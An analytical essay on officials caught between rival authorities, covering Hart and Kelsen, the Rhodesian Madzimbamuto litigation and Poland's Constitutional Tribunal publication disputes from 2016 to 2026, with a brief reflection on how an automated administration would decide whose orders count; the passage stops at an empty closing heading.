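# Officials between rival authorities: constitutional crises abroad and what an automated administration would have done

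## Rival authorities and the law an official can rely on

In a dual-authority crisis, two authorities each claim the legal right to command the same officials, and neither accepts the other's claim. The two may be a president and a parliament, a government and a constitutional court, or two politicians who both say they are head of state. The state's printers, paymasters, judges, soldiers and prison staff then receive conflicting orders. Officials in Russia in 1993, Pakistan in 2007, Honduras in 2009 and South Korea in 2024 all had to act during such a dispute.

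An ordinary unlawful order is simpler to deal with than conflicting orders from rival authorities. Suppose a minister tells a payments clerk to send public money to the minister's brother. The clerk may be frightened, and she may lose her job if she refuses, but she knows that the minister is her superior, that the statute binds him, and that an auditor or a court can overrule him. Now suppose that parliament has voted to remove the minister, the minister says the vote was void, and both have respectable lawyers. Parliament's nominee orders the clerk to stop a payment, and the minister orders her to make it. She can be brave and law-abiding and still not know what to do, because each order is unlawful if the other claimant is right.

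### Which conflicts count as crises

Most quarrels between institutions never get this far. In *Constitutional Crises*, the American constitutional lawyers Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin (2008) tried to give "constitutional crisis" a stricter meaning, noting that a Chief Justice of the United States had recently applied the term to judges' pay. On their account, a constitution is meant to keep struggles for power inside legal politics, and a crisis is a moment when it is in danger of failing to do so. They describe three types. In a Type One crisis, leaders publicly violate the constitution because they believe that circumstances demand it. In a Type Two crisis, everyone keeps to the constitutional forms, and this leads to disaster. In a Type Three crisis, open disagreement about what the constitution means goes beyond lawsuits and ordinary protest, until crowds fill the streets, armies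 mobilise and somebody uses or threatens force.

Balkin (2023), in *Our Continuing Constitutional Crisis*, later widened the first category to include a leader who professes loyalty to the constitution while plotting against it. He also describes a special case of Type Two, in which the constitution appears not to specify who has the power to act, leaving the government paralysed.

A dual-authority crisis can fall under any of these headings. If the constitution leaves the point open, it is Balkin's special case. If one claimant knows his legal argument is a pretence, it is Type One, and once troops move it is Type Three. The typology is therefore useful to a historian but of little use to the clerk, who would have to know which claimant was right before she could classify her situation.

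Levinson and Balkin argue that the disputed American election of 2000 produced no constitutional crisis, and *What is a constitutional crisis?* (2017), a post on Josh Blackman's legal blog, quotes them with approval. Al Gore almost immediately treated the Supreme Court's ruling against him as legally valid, so no official had to choose between two presidents. A dual-authority crisis requires a loser who does not accept that he has lost. In such crises, the court that would normally settle the matter is often itself one of the claimants, or its own membership is in dispute.

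### Hart, Kelsen and a circle

The clerk may not be able to find the answer by looking it up. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He gives the example of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order because a statute authorised it, and the statute because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain stops there because no further rule makes this last one valid.

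Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the shared practice by which officials identify valid law. He argued that the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris cannot be the wrong length in metres. It exists only because courts and other officials use it. Ordinary citizens need only obey the resulting laws, even if out of fear or habit, but officials have to accept the rule as a common standard and treat departures from it as lapses. Hart thought that if each judge followed the rule only for his own part and did not mind what the others did, there would no longer be a single legal system.

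Hart had in mind South Africa in the 1950s, where the legislature passed measures that the courts declared invalid. The legislature then created a special appeal court to hear such cases, and it reversed the judges' rulings. The ordinary courts held that the law creating the new court was invalid and its judgments void. Nothing in the law could have ended this exchange, which stopped only because the government decided it was unwise to go on. Hart did not conclude that South African law had ceased to exist, since most legal business went on as before. But officials no longer shared a rule on that one constitutional question, and an observer could only describe the split and note its danger.

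For an official inside the split this is cold comfort. What counts as law depends on what officials accept, and she is an official asking what to accept. In a normal year she can get out of this circle by watching her colleagues: if nearly all of them treat the constitutional court's rulings as final, that is a fact about her country and she can rely on it. In a dual-authority crisis her colleagues are divided, or are waiting to see what she does, and the fact she is looking for does not exist yet. Her own act will help to make it. (The editor's notes to the book's third edition point to a more general circle in Hart's theory, that law identifies the officials whose practice identifies the law, and cite attempts to resolve it. A solution would explain how a legal system can exist at all, which is not the clerk's problem.)

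The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen seems to offer a solution. According to Hart's notes, Kelsen held that a rule is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that is effective on the whole. Effectiveness is not sufficient, because lawyers must also presuppose a "basic norm" that the constitution ought to be obeyed. Hart disagreed with both requirements. He thought the ultimate test of law was a matter of observable fact, so lawyers had nothing to presuppose, and that a person could still talk meaningfully about validity under a system that was no longer effective, as an exiled White Russian does when he claims his estate under Tsarist law.

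An official who took Kelsen's condition as advice would look at who actually governs. Judges have found this useful after successful coups, as Pakistan's Supreme Court did in 1958. It works badly while the contest is still going on, because a government is effective when officials obey it, and whom to obey is what the official is trying to decide. Kelsen's condition also applies to a legal order as a whole, which in many dual-authority crises is working well. People pay taxes and courts hear divorces under a constitution that both claimants profess to uphold, but none of that shows which claimant may dismiss the head of the army.

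### The doctrines of ordinary law

Lawyers also have more modest tools, such as the presumption that official acts are valid. Under it, an official may treat an order from above as properly made until a competent body sets it aside. Any large administration relies on this presumption daily, and it is sound guidance when there is only one order. But if two orders conflict, the presumption supports both, and it may be disputed which body is competent to set either aside.

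The de facto officer doctrine protects the public when someone has exercised an office without a valid legal right to it. If a registrar's appointment turns out to have been defective, the couples she married stay married. Courts apply the doctrine afterwards, for the benefit of people who relied on the office. It does not help a subordinate decide whom to obey at the time, and it fits awkwardly where two people claim the office at once. An English statute of 1495 similarly protected those who served the king "for the time being" from conviction for treason. The jurist William Blackstone read it as excusing obedience to a king in fact, without commanding anybody to oppose the king in law, so it offered useful protection but no guidance on which order to carry out.

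The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders seems more reliable, but it helps an official only when the dispute turns violent. It depends on what the order is and hardly at all on who gives it, so a soldier told to shoot prisoners must refuse whichever president gives the order. Most orders in a dual-authority crisis, however, look harmless, such as orders to print a page, pay a salary or swear someone in. Their legality depends entirely on the authority of the person giving them, which is what the two sides dispute.

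The remaining argument is necessity, which holds that a court may uphold acts done without lawful authority because the alternative is chaos. Judges have usually kept it narrow. In the eighteenth-century trial of men who had arrested the lawful Governor of Madras, Lord Mansfield told the jury that the need must be imminent and extreme, with no other remedy available. The argument's hardest modern test came in Rhodesia.

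### Rhodesia after 1965

Southern Rhodesia was a British colony with its own legislature when, on 11 November 1965, its prime minister, Ian Smith, and his ministers declared it independent. The same day the Governor, who represented the Crown, announced that the ministers no longer held office. He called on citizens to do nothing to further the aims of the illegal authorities and, within that limit, to maintain law and order and carry on with their normal tasks. He said this applied equally to the judiciary, the armed services, the police and the public service. The ministers ignored their dismissal. A week later the British government made an Order in Council, a law issued in the Queen's name under an Act of Parliament, which took away the local legislature's power to make laws and declared void anything done in defiance of the Order.

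On 6 November 1965 the justice minister, Desmond Lardner-Burke, ordered Daniel Madzimbamuto's detention without trial. The order was lawful under a state of emergency that would lapse after three months unless the legislature renewed it. It lapsed on 4 February 1966. The Smith government extended it under its own new constitution and kept Madzimbamuto in detention. His wife, Stella, sued the minister and the governor of Gwelo prison.

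The Rhodesian judges disagreed about why the government's acts might bind anyone. The two trial judges held that the Smith government was unlawful, but that its emergency regulations had to stand out of necessity because it was the only effective government in the country. On appeal, the Chief Justice, Sir Hugh Beadle, reasoned that a government in actual control, and likely to remain so, could lawfully do whatever its predecessor could have done. Another judge thought that subjects owed obedience to whoever held sovereign power at the time. Justice Fieldsend, by contrast, reasoned that a court created by a constitution cannot recognise any government except the one appointed under it, but he still upheld particular acts out of necessity.

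The case reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the colonies, as *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke* (1968). By four to one, the court declared the emergency regulations invalid, along with any detention order made under them. The majority held that two governments still struggling for control cannot both be lawful, so a court sitting in the territory has to choose between them. They accepted the results of cases from Uganda and Pakistan in which judges had upheld a new regime, because the new rulers there had no rival left. Britain was still trying to regain Rhodesia, so they held that Smith's government could not be lawful, however firm its control. They allowed that there might be a general principle of necessity, but held that it could not override Parliament, which had already legislated.

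This law was clear, but it gave a civil servant very little guidance. The majority said expressly that it was not for them to consider how loyal citizens could now carry on with their normal tasks. By then London had made 38 Orders in Council affecting Rhodesia, but none provided for the colony's everyday government. No British minister had used the executive powers that the Order gave him, so an official who wanted to obey only the lawful side would have received no instructions.

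Lord Pearce, dissenting, based his judgment on that gap. He wrote that the civil service and police would become unworkable within hours, days or at most weeks if nobody recognised any directions from the top. The lawful government knew this and had told officials to carry on. It had made no provision for paying the judges, and in 1967 it had even appointed one of them acting Chief Justice. Lord Pearce would have upheld an act of the illegal government if the ordinary running of the state reasonably required it, if it did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and if it did not directly help the usurpation or conflict with the lawful sovereign's policy. In his view, officials should follow routine orders and refuse those that actively furthered the rebellion.

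Lord Pearce's test is the most usable part of the litigation because it lets an official judge each order separately instead of picking one ruler for all purposes. One weakness is that it relied heavily on the Governor's message, which in effect gave officials one claimant's permission to go on working under the other. Few crises supply such a message. The test is also loose enough to cover doubtful cases. Lord Pearce would have upheld Madzimbamuto's detention, reasoning that the lawful government could have ordered it and probably would have, though he admitted that the case might be near the limit. Imprisonment without trial is not obviously part of the ordinary running of a country, and it is easy to see how it helps a rebel government stay in power.

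Smith's government did not accept the court that made the ruling, the Privy Council, and Lord Pearce noted that it acknowledged no right of appeal there. Rhodesian judges then concluded that none of them could stay on under the old constitution without acquiescing in breaches of the Order in Council. They reasoned that leaving might cause chaos, so they stayed, and they held that they could do so only on the basis that Smith's government was now the lawful one.

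Private people suffered too. *De Facto Officials and Usurpers*, a comment in the McGill Law Journal, describes *Adams v. Adams*, in which an English court refused to recognise a divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after Rhodesia's declaration of independence. A century earlier, in *Texas v. White*, the United States Supreme Court had listed examples of acts that should generally stand even when they came from an unlawful government, starting with those on marriage and domestic relations. The American judges were writing after the Confederate rebellion had failed, when they could be generous at little risk.

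### Four answers and the formal step

For any single order, an official caught between two claimants can only obey one side, obey the other, wait, or resign. Lord Pearce's civil servant chooses differently for different orders, obeying the usurper's orders about the hospitals and refusing those about the rebellion.

The choice matters most when the official controls a formal step without which an order has no practical effect, such as publishing a judgment, taking an oath, releasing money or opening a gate. The Privy Council could declare Madzimbamuto's detention unlawful, but only the prison staff could let him out. The official who controls such a step may be quite junior and may never have expected to decide anything.

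Waiting can be neutral, but not when one claimant needs the official to act and the other needs only inaction. In Balkin's example, President James Buchanan believed in the winter before the American Civil War that secession was illegal but that he had no power to stop it, and his restraint served the seceding states. Balkin thinks such paralysis seldom lasts, because somebody soon finds a theory that lets him act, as Abraham Lincoln did on taking office. An official who resigns avoids acting personally but leaves the decision to a successor, whom one of the claimants will probably choose. An official who obeys either side risks punishment if the other wins, which is the danger the statute of 1495 was meant to relieve.

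If the official is a machine, somebody has to settle beforehand whose orders count, either through training or by a decision rule (a fixed instruction about which of two conflicting orders to carry out). Copies of one system at every desk would also tend to give the same answer at the same moment, whereas Hart's rule of recognition grows out of the separate choices of many people. Even a law-following AI, meaning an agent designed to refuse illegal orders, would need a way to determine whose orders count before it could sort legal orders from illegal ones.

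## Poland 2016–2018: judgments withheld from the official journal

In March 2016 the Polish government refused to print a judgment of the Constitutional Tribunal in the official journal, the Journal of Laws. The Tribunal reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, and under that constitution its judgments take effect on publication. Judges, tax offices and local councils therefore had to decide how to treat rulings that the Tribunal considered final but the government did not recognize. The dispute had started a few months earlier, over who was entitled to sit on the Tribunal.

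### The dispute over seats

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's fifteen judges for single nine-year terms. Five terms ended in late 2015, around a general election. Three ended on 6 November, while the old Sejm was still in office, and two in December, after the new Sejm had met. A transitional provision in a new Act on the Tribunal, passed that June, let the old Sejm fill all five seats, and it did so on 8 October. *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016), a report for the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, records that the foundation warned senators in June that the provision might be unconstitutional.

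The election on 25 October gave a majority to Law and Justice, until then in opposition. President Andrzej Duda, who had been its candidate, refused to swear in the judges the old Sejm had elected. On 25 November the new Sejm declared the October elections of judges void. The Tribunal asked it to wait for a ruling before electing anyone else, but on 2 December the Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them overnight. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled the three seats falling vacant in November but had no right to fill the two falling vacant in December. Under this ruling, Duda had sworn in three judges whose election was invalid while refusing to swear in three who had been validly elected.

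In March 2016 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, concluded that both the old and the new majority had acted unconstitutionally, as the Council of Europe's *Poland should settle its constitutional crisis* (2016) reports. The parties had also switched legal positions. Law and Justice deputies challenged the June Act in October 2015 and withdrew the challenge after winning the election. A week later deputies from Civic Platform, which had led the old majority, filed a partly similar challenge to the Act that their own side had passed.

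The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave cases to the two December judges whose seats had been properly vacant and kept the other three from sitting. From January 2016 the Tribunal therefore worked with twelve judges.

### Article 190

The first paragraph of Article 190 of the Polish constitution makes the Tribunal's judgments final and binding on everyone. The second requires each judgment to be published immediately in the official journal that carried the law under review, and the third provides that the judgment takes effect on the day of publication. These provisions are consistent as long as judgments are published, but if the publisher refuses, officials can cite the first paragraph to treat a judgment as binding or the third to ignore it.

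Governments in some other countries have less room to block a ruling by withholding publication. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal*, adopted in October 2016, compares several systems. In Germany, a constitutional court ruling takes effect when the court delivers it, and publication only makes it known. Austria's chancellor must publish a ruling that annuls a statute, but the ruling binds the parties from the day they receive it. Belgium is closest to Poland because an annulment there has legal authority only after publication, but publication is automatic and depends on the court alone. Poland's constitution also made a ruling's effect depend on publication but left publication to the executive, which caused no harm until the executive became a party to the dispute.

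The Venice Commission concluded that a judgment must have legal force from the moment the court issues it, regardless of who prints it. It based this conclusion on the independence of courts and on practice abroad, and the argument is persuasive as a principle of constitutional design. A Polish official still had to take the third paragraph into account, which the government's critics did not deny.

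### Judgment K 47/15

On 15 December 2015, Law and Justice deputies introduced the law that led to the refusal, and it was in force by 28 December. It required at least thirteen judges for a sitting of the full bench and a two-thirds majority for the bench's decisions. The Tribunal had to take cases in the order they arrived and, with some exceptions, wait six months after notifying the parties before holding a hearing. The president and the justice minister could now start disciplinary proceedings against the Tribunal's judges.

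The Tribunal had twelve judges and needed thirteen to sit as a full bench. It could reach thirteen only if Duda swore in one of the October judges or Rzepliński admitted one of the disputed December judges. Duda had already refused, so in practice the Tribunal could either admit a December judge or stop sitting as a full bench.

The First President of the Supreme Court, the ombudsman, the National Council of the Judiciary and two groups of deputies challenged the new law. The Tribunal heard the case with its twelve judges on 8 and 9 March 2016, under the older rules, and struck down the amendments in judgment K 47/15.

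The government replied that there was no judgment to publish. Article 197 of the constitution leaves the Tribunal's organisation and procedure to statute. The statute in force on 9 March required thirteen judges, and only twelve had signed. When a Venice Commission delegation visited Warsaw in September, it heard several versions of this argument. The Prime Minister's Chancellery said it checked only whether the Tribunal had followed the right procedure, not the content of its rulings. The justice ministry treated the judgment as absolutely void. Deputies from the majority quoted the maxim *dura lex, sed lex* (the law is harsh, but it is the law) and would not discuss whether this law was constitutional. Neither the Chancellery nor the ministry could name a legal basis for letting the executive check a court's judgments.

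The Tribunal answered that it could not apply the rules whose validity it was examining. If it had obeyed them, it could not have sat, and parliament could then have shielded any statute about the Tribunal from review by including a condition the Tribunal could not meet. Article 195 of the constitution, which makes the Tribunal's judges subject only to the constitution, gave the argument some textual support. The Venice Commission accepted this reasoning in its March opinion and saw no alternative to what the Tribunal had done.

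A court that decides which procedural statutes bind it is a judge in its own cause, and a less scrupulous court could use the same reasoning to escape any rule it found inconvenient. But even if the judgment was defective, the government still had to show who had the authority to declare it so. The Venice Commission argued that only a court could, which in this case meant the Tribunal itself. The alternative was to leave the decision to the prime minister, whose own majority had passed the amendments. An official who thought the Tribunal was wrong about the quorum would still have found nothing in Polish law that allowed the prime minister to withhold the judgment for that reason.

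### The letter to the Government Legislation Centre

The formal step in this case was publication in the Journal of Laws. Under Polish statutes, the Tribunal's president orders publication and the prime minister issues the journal with the help of the Government Legislation Centre, which Jolanta Rusiniak headed in 2016. Rzepliński gave the order, but Prime Minister Beata Szydło did not carry it out, and the Centre printed nothing. Fox News reported that the government's spokesman repeated the refusal the day after the Venice Commission's March opinion. The Chancellery never sent the Tribunal a written explanation, and later told the visiting delegation that the Tribunal had been able to learn of the decision from the media.

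On 17 March the national ombudsman, Adam Bodnar (2016), wrote to Rusiniak. He cited Article 190 and a 2000 statute on official journals, which makes publication compulsory and requires the Journal of Laws to carry the Tribunal's judgments on statutes. He concluded that the legislature had not left publication to the discretion of the Centre's head or the assessment of the prime minister. He asked Rusiniak why the judgment had not appeared and which legal provision permitted the refusal.

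The letter makes a strong case that the judgment had to be published, but it is less clear that the duty was Rusiniak's. The statute that Bodnar cited names the prime minister as the publisher and gives the Centre a supporting role. If Rusiniak had printed the judgment on Rzepliński's order, she would have done something the law assigned to her own superior. Waiting for Szydło, however, meant going along with a decision not to publish, which on Bodnar's reading nobody had the power to make. The Tribunal held that August that the publisher's role is purely technical, which would have favoured printing, but the government refused to publish that judgment too.

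Waiting favoured the government, and it was also much easier for her office to explain than printing would have been.

### Judges, councils and a tax case

Officials outside the government's chain of command had more freedom. In late April 2016 the judges of the Supreme Court, meeting in general assembly, resolved that the Tribunal's judgments are binding even when unpublished. Several local councils declared that they would apply unpublished judgments. The Tribunal kept working and delivered 21 more judgments by the summer, none of which the government published at the time.

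These declarations had little consequence for those who made them until a case depended on one of the unpublished judgments. On 8 August, the Supreme Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes between citizens and public authorities, decided such a case on appeal. It applied a judgment that the Tribunal had delivered on 28 June and the government had not published.

An invented example shows what an official faced before that date. Suppose that in June the Tribunal holds a provision of tax law unconstitutional and the government does not publish the judgment. In July a tax officer has to assess somebody to whom the provision applies. Under the third paragraph of Article 190, the judgment has not taken effect and the provision is still law, but under the first paragraph the judgment already binds her. The Tribunal took a middle position, which the Venice Commission called coherent.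 Under this position, the provision loses the presumption that it is constitutional once the Tribunal has announced its judgment, and officials can no longer apply it. A tax officer normally relies on that presumption when she enforces a statute without asking whether it is valid. But her superiors in the finance ministry answer to the prime minister, who says there is no judgment.

She might do better to compare the possible mistakes. If she collects the tax and the Tribunal's view later prevails, the taxpayer can ask to have the case reopened under a further paragraph of Article 190 and get the money back. If she does not collect it and the judgment never takes effect, the treasury may lose the money for good and she may face disciplinary proceedings. For a tax, applying the provision is the easier mistake to correct, provided that she tells the taxpayer about the judgment and he can appeal.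 The balance would be different if the provision allowed the state to hold someone in custody, because the state cannot give back the time.

A judge hearing the taxpayer's appeal can also set the provision aside because he himself finds it unconstitutional, since the Polish constitution applies directly. He can use the Tribunal's reasons as an argument without deciding whether its judgment is in force. Polish lawyers disagreed about how far ordinary courts could go in doing this, but it did not require the government to publish the judgment.

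The tax officer's position was easier after 8 August because she could expect the highest court reviewing her work to follow the Tribunal. An assessment that ignored the judgment was therefore likely to fail on appeal. The administrative judges had begun to create the settled practice that Hart's official looks for among her colleagues.

### The August judgment

Parliament meanwhile adopted an entirely new Act on the Tribunal on 22 July 2016. It dropped the two-thirds majority and lowered the quorum to eleven, which would have let the government publish future judgments without abandoning its earlier argument. It also required Rzepliński to give cases to the three disputed December judges. The old law had the Tribunal's president "order" publication, but the new one had him "lodge an application" with the prime minister, who could presumably refuse.

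One article dealt with the backlog by directing the government to publish the rulings issued "in breach of the provisions" of the previous Act, except those about laws no longer in force. The Venice Commission pointed out that the exception was aimed at K 47/15, because the amendments struck down in that judgment would lapse with the Act they had amended. An earlier draft had excluded the judgment more openly, by ordering publication only of decisions made after 10 March.

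This time the Tribunal had two weeks between the Act's publication and its entry into force. It ruled on 11 August, in case K 39/16, so it did not have to sit under the rules it was reviewing. The judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 11 sierpnia 2016 r* (2016), again lists twelve judges. They struck down the duty to admit the three December judges, the "application" procedure, the article about the backlog, and several rules that would have let a minority of judges or the prosecutor general delay cases. Three judges elected by the new Sejm took part and dissented. The Venice Commission thought their participation supported the judgment's legitimacy, since people do not usually dissent from something they regard as void.

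The government refused to publish this judgment too, saying that the Tribunal had not followed the December amendments. On 16 August it published the 21 other unpublished judgments, relying on the article that the Tribunal had just annulled. They included the June judgment that the Supreme Administrative Court had applied. This largely ended the problem for taxpayers and most other people. The two judgments still missing concerned the Tribunal's own rules.

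A representative of the Senate majority told the delegation that there was no longer any procedure for publishing judgments, because the August judgment had annulled the article on the backlog. The delegation asked how a judgment that the majority considered illegal could have annulled anything, and received no reply.

### The prosecutors

Polish law punishes officials who fail in their duties to the detriment of a public or private interest, so prosecutors had to decide whether the refusal to publish was a crime. The prosecutor's office for Warsaw's Praga district declined to open a case over K 47/15. According to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Court order prosecutor's office to reopen investigation*, the office reasoned that the failure to publish the judgment had harmed neither interest. That reasoning is difficult to accept, because the judgment concerned whether the constitutional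 court could function.

The foundation appealed, and on 13 October 2016 a Warsaw district court revoked the decision. The foundation's lawyer, Marcin Wolny, called this only a moral success. The prosecutors could still discontinue the case later, and the foundation could not then appeal again. Since March 2016 the justice minister had also been the prosecutor general, so the head of the service that would investigate the prime minister was a member of her cabinet.

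Rzepliński was under investigation as well. On 18 August one of the three disputed judges had filed a criminal complaint against him for keeping them from their work. The case went to prosecutors in Katowice, reportedly because the Warsaw office was overloaded. The investigation formally concerned the events and named no suspect. *Naciski prokuratury na prezesa Trybunału Konstytucyjnego to psucie państwa prawa* (2016), a statement by the Polish think tank FOR, nevertheless described it as pressure on him. It argued that Rzepliński could not admit the three judges without breaking the constitution, since the Tribunal had just annulled the provision requiring him to.

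FOR also noticed an inconsistency between the two prosecutors' offices. When the Praga prosecutors declined to investigate the prime minister, they said that it was not for them to settle constitutional disputes. The complaint against Rzepliński depended on the same dispute, since he had committed no offence if the three judges had never been validly elected. If the Katowice office had taken the same view of its role, it would have had no case to pursue.

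### June 2018 and afterwards

On 5 June 2018 the government published the operative part of the August judgment as item 1078 of that year's Journal of Laws. It published K 47/15 at the same time, more than two years after the Tribunal had delivered it. An official note above the August judgment described it as "issued in breach of the provisions of the Act of 25 June 2015" and added that it concerned a law no longer in force. The law was indeed no longer in force, so publication changed nothing for any official. The claim of a breach repeated the wording of the article on the backlog, which the August judgment had struck down as an unconstitutional attempt by parliament to pass judgment on the Tribunal's rulings. The Tribunal prints the same note at the head of its own edition of the text.

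The people involved seem to have faced few legal consequences. Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016. Szydło remained prime minister until December 2017 and later went to the European Parliament. No trial over the refusal to publish is publicly known, even though Law and Justice lost power in 2023 and Bodnar, who had written the letter to Rusiniak, then served as justice minister and prosecutor general for a year and a half.

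The argument from the third paragraph of Article 190 has since helped Law and Justice's opponents. The government that replaced the party has also left Tribunal judgments unpublished. In April 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo ws. rzekomego zamachu stanu. Jeden z wątków umorzony*, Warsaw prosecutors cleared deputies who had acted against one such judgment, partly because it had not been published when the Sejm voted and so had not taken effect.

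## Poland since 2023: rival claims to the same court and offices

Donald Tusk's coalition took over from the Law and Justice government in December 2023, having promised to repair the Constitutional Tribunal. Within months it was withholding the Tribunal's judgments from the official journal, as the Law and Justice government had done in 2016. By the end of October 2026, two people claimed to head the Tribunal, and on one Saturday each sent the staff written instructions about coming to work.

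### Why publication stopped again

When Tusk took office, judges elected under Law and Justice filled the Tribunal. Three of them, one of the original disputed judges and the successors of two others who had died, held seats that the old Sejm had validly filled in 2015. Julia Przyłębska had been president of the Tribunal since December 2016. Bogdan Święczkowski, who had been National Prosecutor under Law and Justice, succeeded her in December 2024. The political scientist Aleks Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*, records that the opposition parties of the day, much of the Polish legal profession and much of the EU's political establishment regarded the Tribunal as captured, meaning that its members had been chosen to rule for one side.

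In March 2024 the Sejm's new majority passed a resolution declaring that the three were not judges and that Przyłębska was not the lawful president. It also warned public bodies that acting on rulings the Tribunal had issued in breach of the law might itself be illegal. The government then stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. The Hungarian daily Népszava's report *Botrányok közepette nevezte ki a lengyel államfő az alkotmánybíróság új elnökét* puts the number of unpublished rulings at 21 by December 2024. Beata Szydło's government had also held back 21 rulings in the summer of 2016.

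The government's legal argument started from *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a Tribunal panel was not a "tribunal established by law" because one of its members had taken a seat that was already filled. The government extended this finding from one panel to the whole Tribunal, arguing that the irregular judges and the irregularly chosen presidents had compromised everything it did. The argument has some merit, since the Tribunal's president assigns judges to cases, but it went further than the European Court had.

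In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court under EU law, because Poland had broken basic rules in appointing three of its judges in December 2015 and its president a year later. The European Commission had sued Poland over two 2021 decisions in which the Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. Fifteen judges upheld the Commission's case in full, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's report *Polský ústavní soud není nezávislý a nestranný, uvedl Soudní dvůr EU*. They held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity as a defence.

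A state that loses such a case must comply without delay or risk financial penalties. But the judgment did not specify which of the Tribunal's past rulings Polish officials should disregard, or which Polish authority had the power to remedy the Tribunal's defects. It also came about 21 months after the Sejm's resolution, so it cannot have prompted the original decision to stop publishing the Tribunal's rulings.

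### The case for publishing

Law and Justice could now rely on Article 190 of the constitution, which makes the Tribunal's judgments final and requires their immediate publication. The article does not let the publisher check who sat on the bench. The Sejm also cannot unseat a judge by resolution, because resolutions are not among the constitution's listed sources of generally binding law. In September 2024, parliament passed two statutes to rebuild the Tribunal, but President Andrzej Duda sent them to the Tribunal itself for review.

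Law and Justice went further, arguing that its 2015 appointments were all lawful and corrected an improper attempt by the outgoing majority to entrench its influence. In the party's view, which Szczerbiak sets out at length, the Tribunal exceeded its jurisdiction when it ruled against three of those appointments that December. The party also maintained that the judges' general assembly had properly put forward Przyłębska and then Święczkowski, and that no government may choose which rulings to recognise. Przyłębska called the refusal to publish the Tribunal's rulings a flagrant breach of the constitution and wanted Tusk brought before the State Tribunal, which tries the highest officials.

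The argument from finality is strong, but Law and Justice is in a weak position to make it because the party rejects the ruling of December 2015. Tusk's side has the same problem, since it treats that ruling as final but not later ones. It argues that the court was properly composed when it issued the 2015 ruling but not when it issued the others.

### Two quarrels of 2024

In January 2024 Adam Bodnar, by then justice minister and prosecutor general, told the National Prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, that he did not validly hold his office. The National Prosecutor runs the prosecution service day to day, and dismissing one requires the president's consent, which Duda was unlikely to give. Bodnar argued that the provision used to bring Barski out of retirement in 2022 had already expired by then, so Barski was still retired and did not need to be dismissed. Bodnar put Jacek Bilewicz in charge as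 acting National Prosecutor. Barski, with Duda's support, said he was still in office.

In September three Supreme Court judges agreed with Barski. The ministry rejected their ruling because the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes new judges, had nominated all three after Law and Justice reorganised it in 2018. Prosecutors kept working under Bodnar's appointees, but a defendant could now argue that nobody with valid authority had appointed the prosecutor in his case.

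The other quarrel was about two Law and Justice deputies, Mariusz Kamiński and Maciej Wąsik, who in December 2023 received final prison sentences for abuse of power. The Speaker of the Sejm, Szymon Hołownia, declared their seats vacant, but Duda maintained that he had pardoned them in 2015. By law, appeals against such a declaration go to the Supreme Court's chamber for extraordinary review, which consisted of judges proposed by the reorganised Council. That chamber annulled Hołownia's decisions. Hołownia had sent the appeals to the labour chamber instead, and it dismissed Kamiński's. The guards at the entrance to parliament take their orders from the Speaker and could hardly have been expected to decide which chamber had jurisdiction. When the two men came to parliament in February 2024, the guards kept them out.

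### Judges without a presidential oath

Tusk's majority did not fill vacancies on the Tribunal until 2026. Waldemar Żurek, who had followed Bodnar as justice minister and prosecutor general, said he was waiting for the EU judgment. In March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges. President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, swore in two of them at the start of April and refused the other four, citing doubts about their election. On 9 April the four took the oath at a ceremony in parliament instead, but Święczkowski would not let them hear cases. By September the Sejm had elected eight judges in all, and Nawrocki eventually accepted three of them. The five he refused included Maciej Berek, who came directly from Tusk's government.

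The legal question is what it means to take an oath before the president. The requirement comes from a 2016 statute, as Gândul's *Ce este „Curtea Constituțională” din Polonia*, a Romanian guide to the dispute, notes, although Szczerbiak reports that Nawrocki's side attributes it to the constitution. Żurek relied on the statute's wording, saying in the Rzeczpospolita interview *Korwin-Piotrowska miała cenzurować krytyczne dla rządu opinie. Minister Żurek odpowiada* that the Polish word *wobec* ("before" or "towards") does not mean "in the presence of". On his reading, a judge who recites the oath in public and informs the president has complied with the law.

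That is a strained reading of a rule that everyone had previously followed by going to the presidential palace. The alternative is also hard to accept, because it gives the president a veto over judges whom the Sejm must choose under the constitution. Rzeczpospolita's *Sędzia Ferek o odbijaniu TK* (2026), an article by a serving judge, blames both sides. Ferek writes that a judge's service begins only with the oath, which favours Święczkowski, but that the president had a duty to accept the oath and failed to do so. He adds that the Sejm had met its own deadline for nominations in only two of the six cases, which gave Nawrocki a pretext for refusing the other four.

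Święczkowski refused to give new judges rooms and cases, and the officials who carried out his refusal were the first to be charged. In late September, prosecutors charged two senior Tribunal officials over their part in keeping the new judges from their posts, according to Notes From Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026). Prosecutors could not yet charge Święczkowski because, unlike his subordinates, he had a Tribunal judge's immunity, which only the Tribunal's own judges could lift. He responded by opening proceedings that could remove the three new judges he had admitted.

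The Strasbourg court had meanwhile told the Polish authorities, in an interim measure, not to obstruct the judges' work. This gave an administrator at the Tribunal a reason to let the judges in that did not depend on Tusk's government, though following it meant disobeying the man who ran the building.

### The suspension of 30 October

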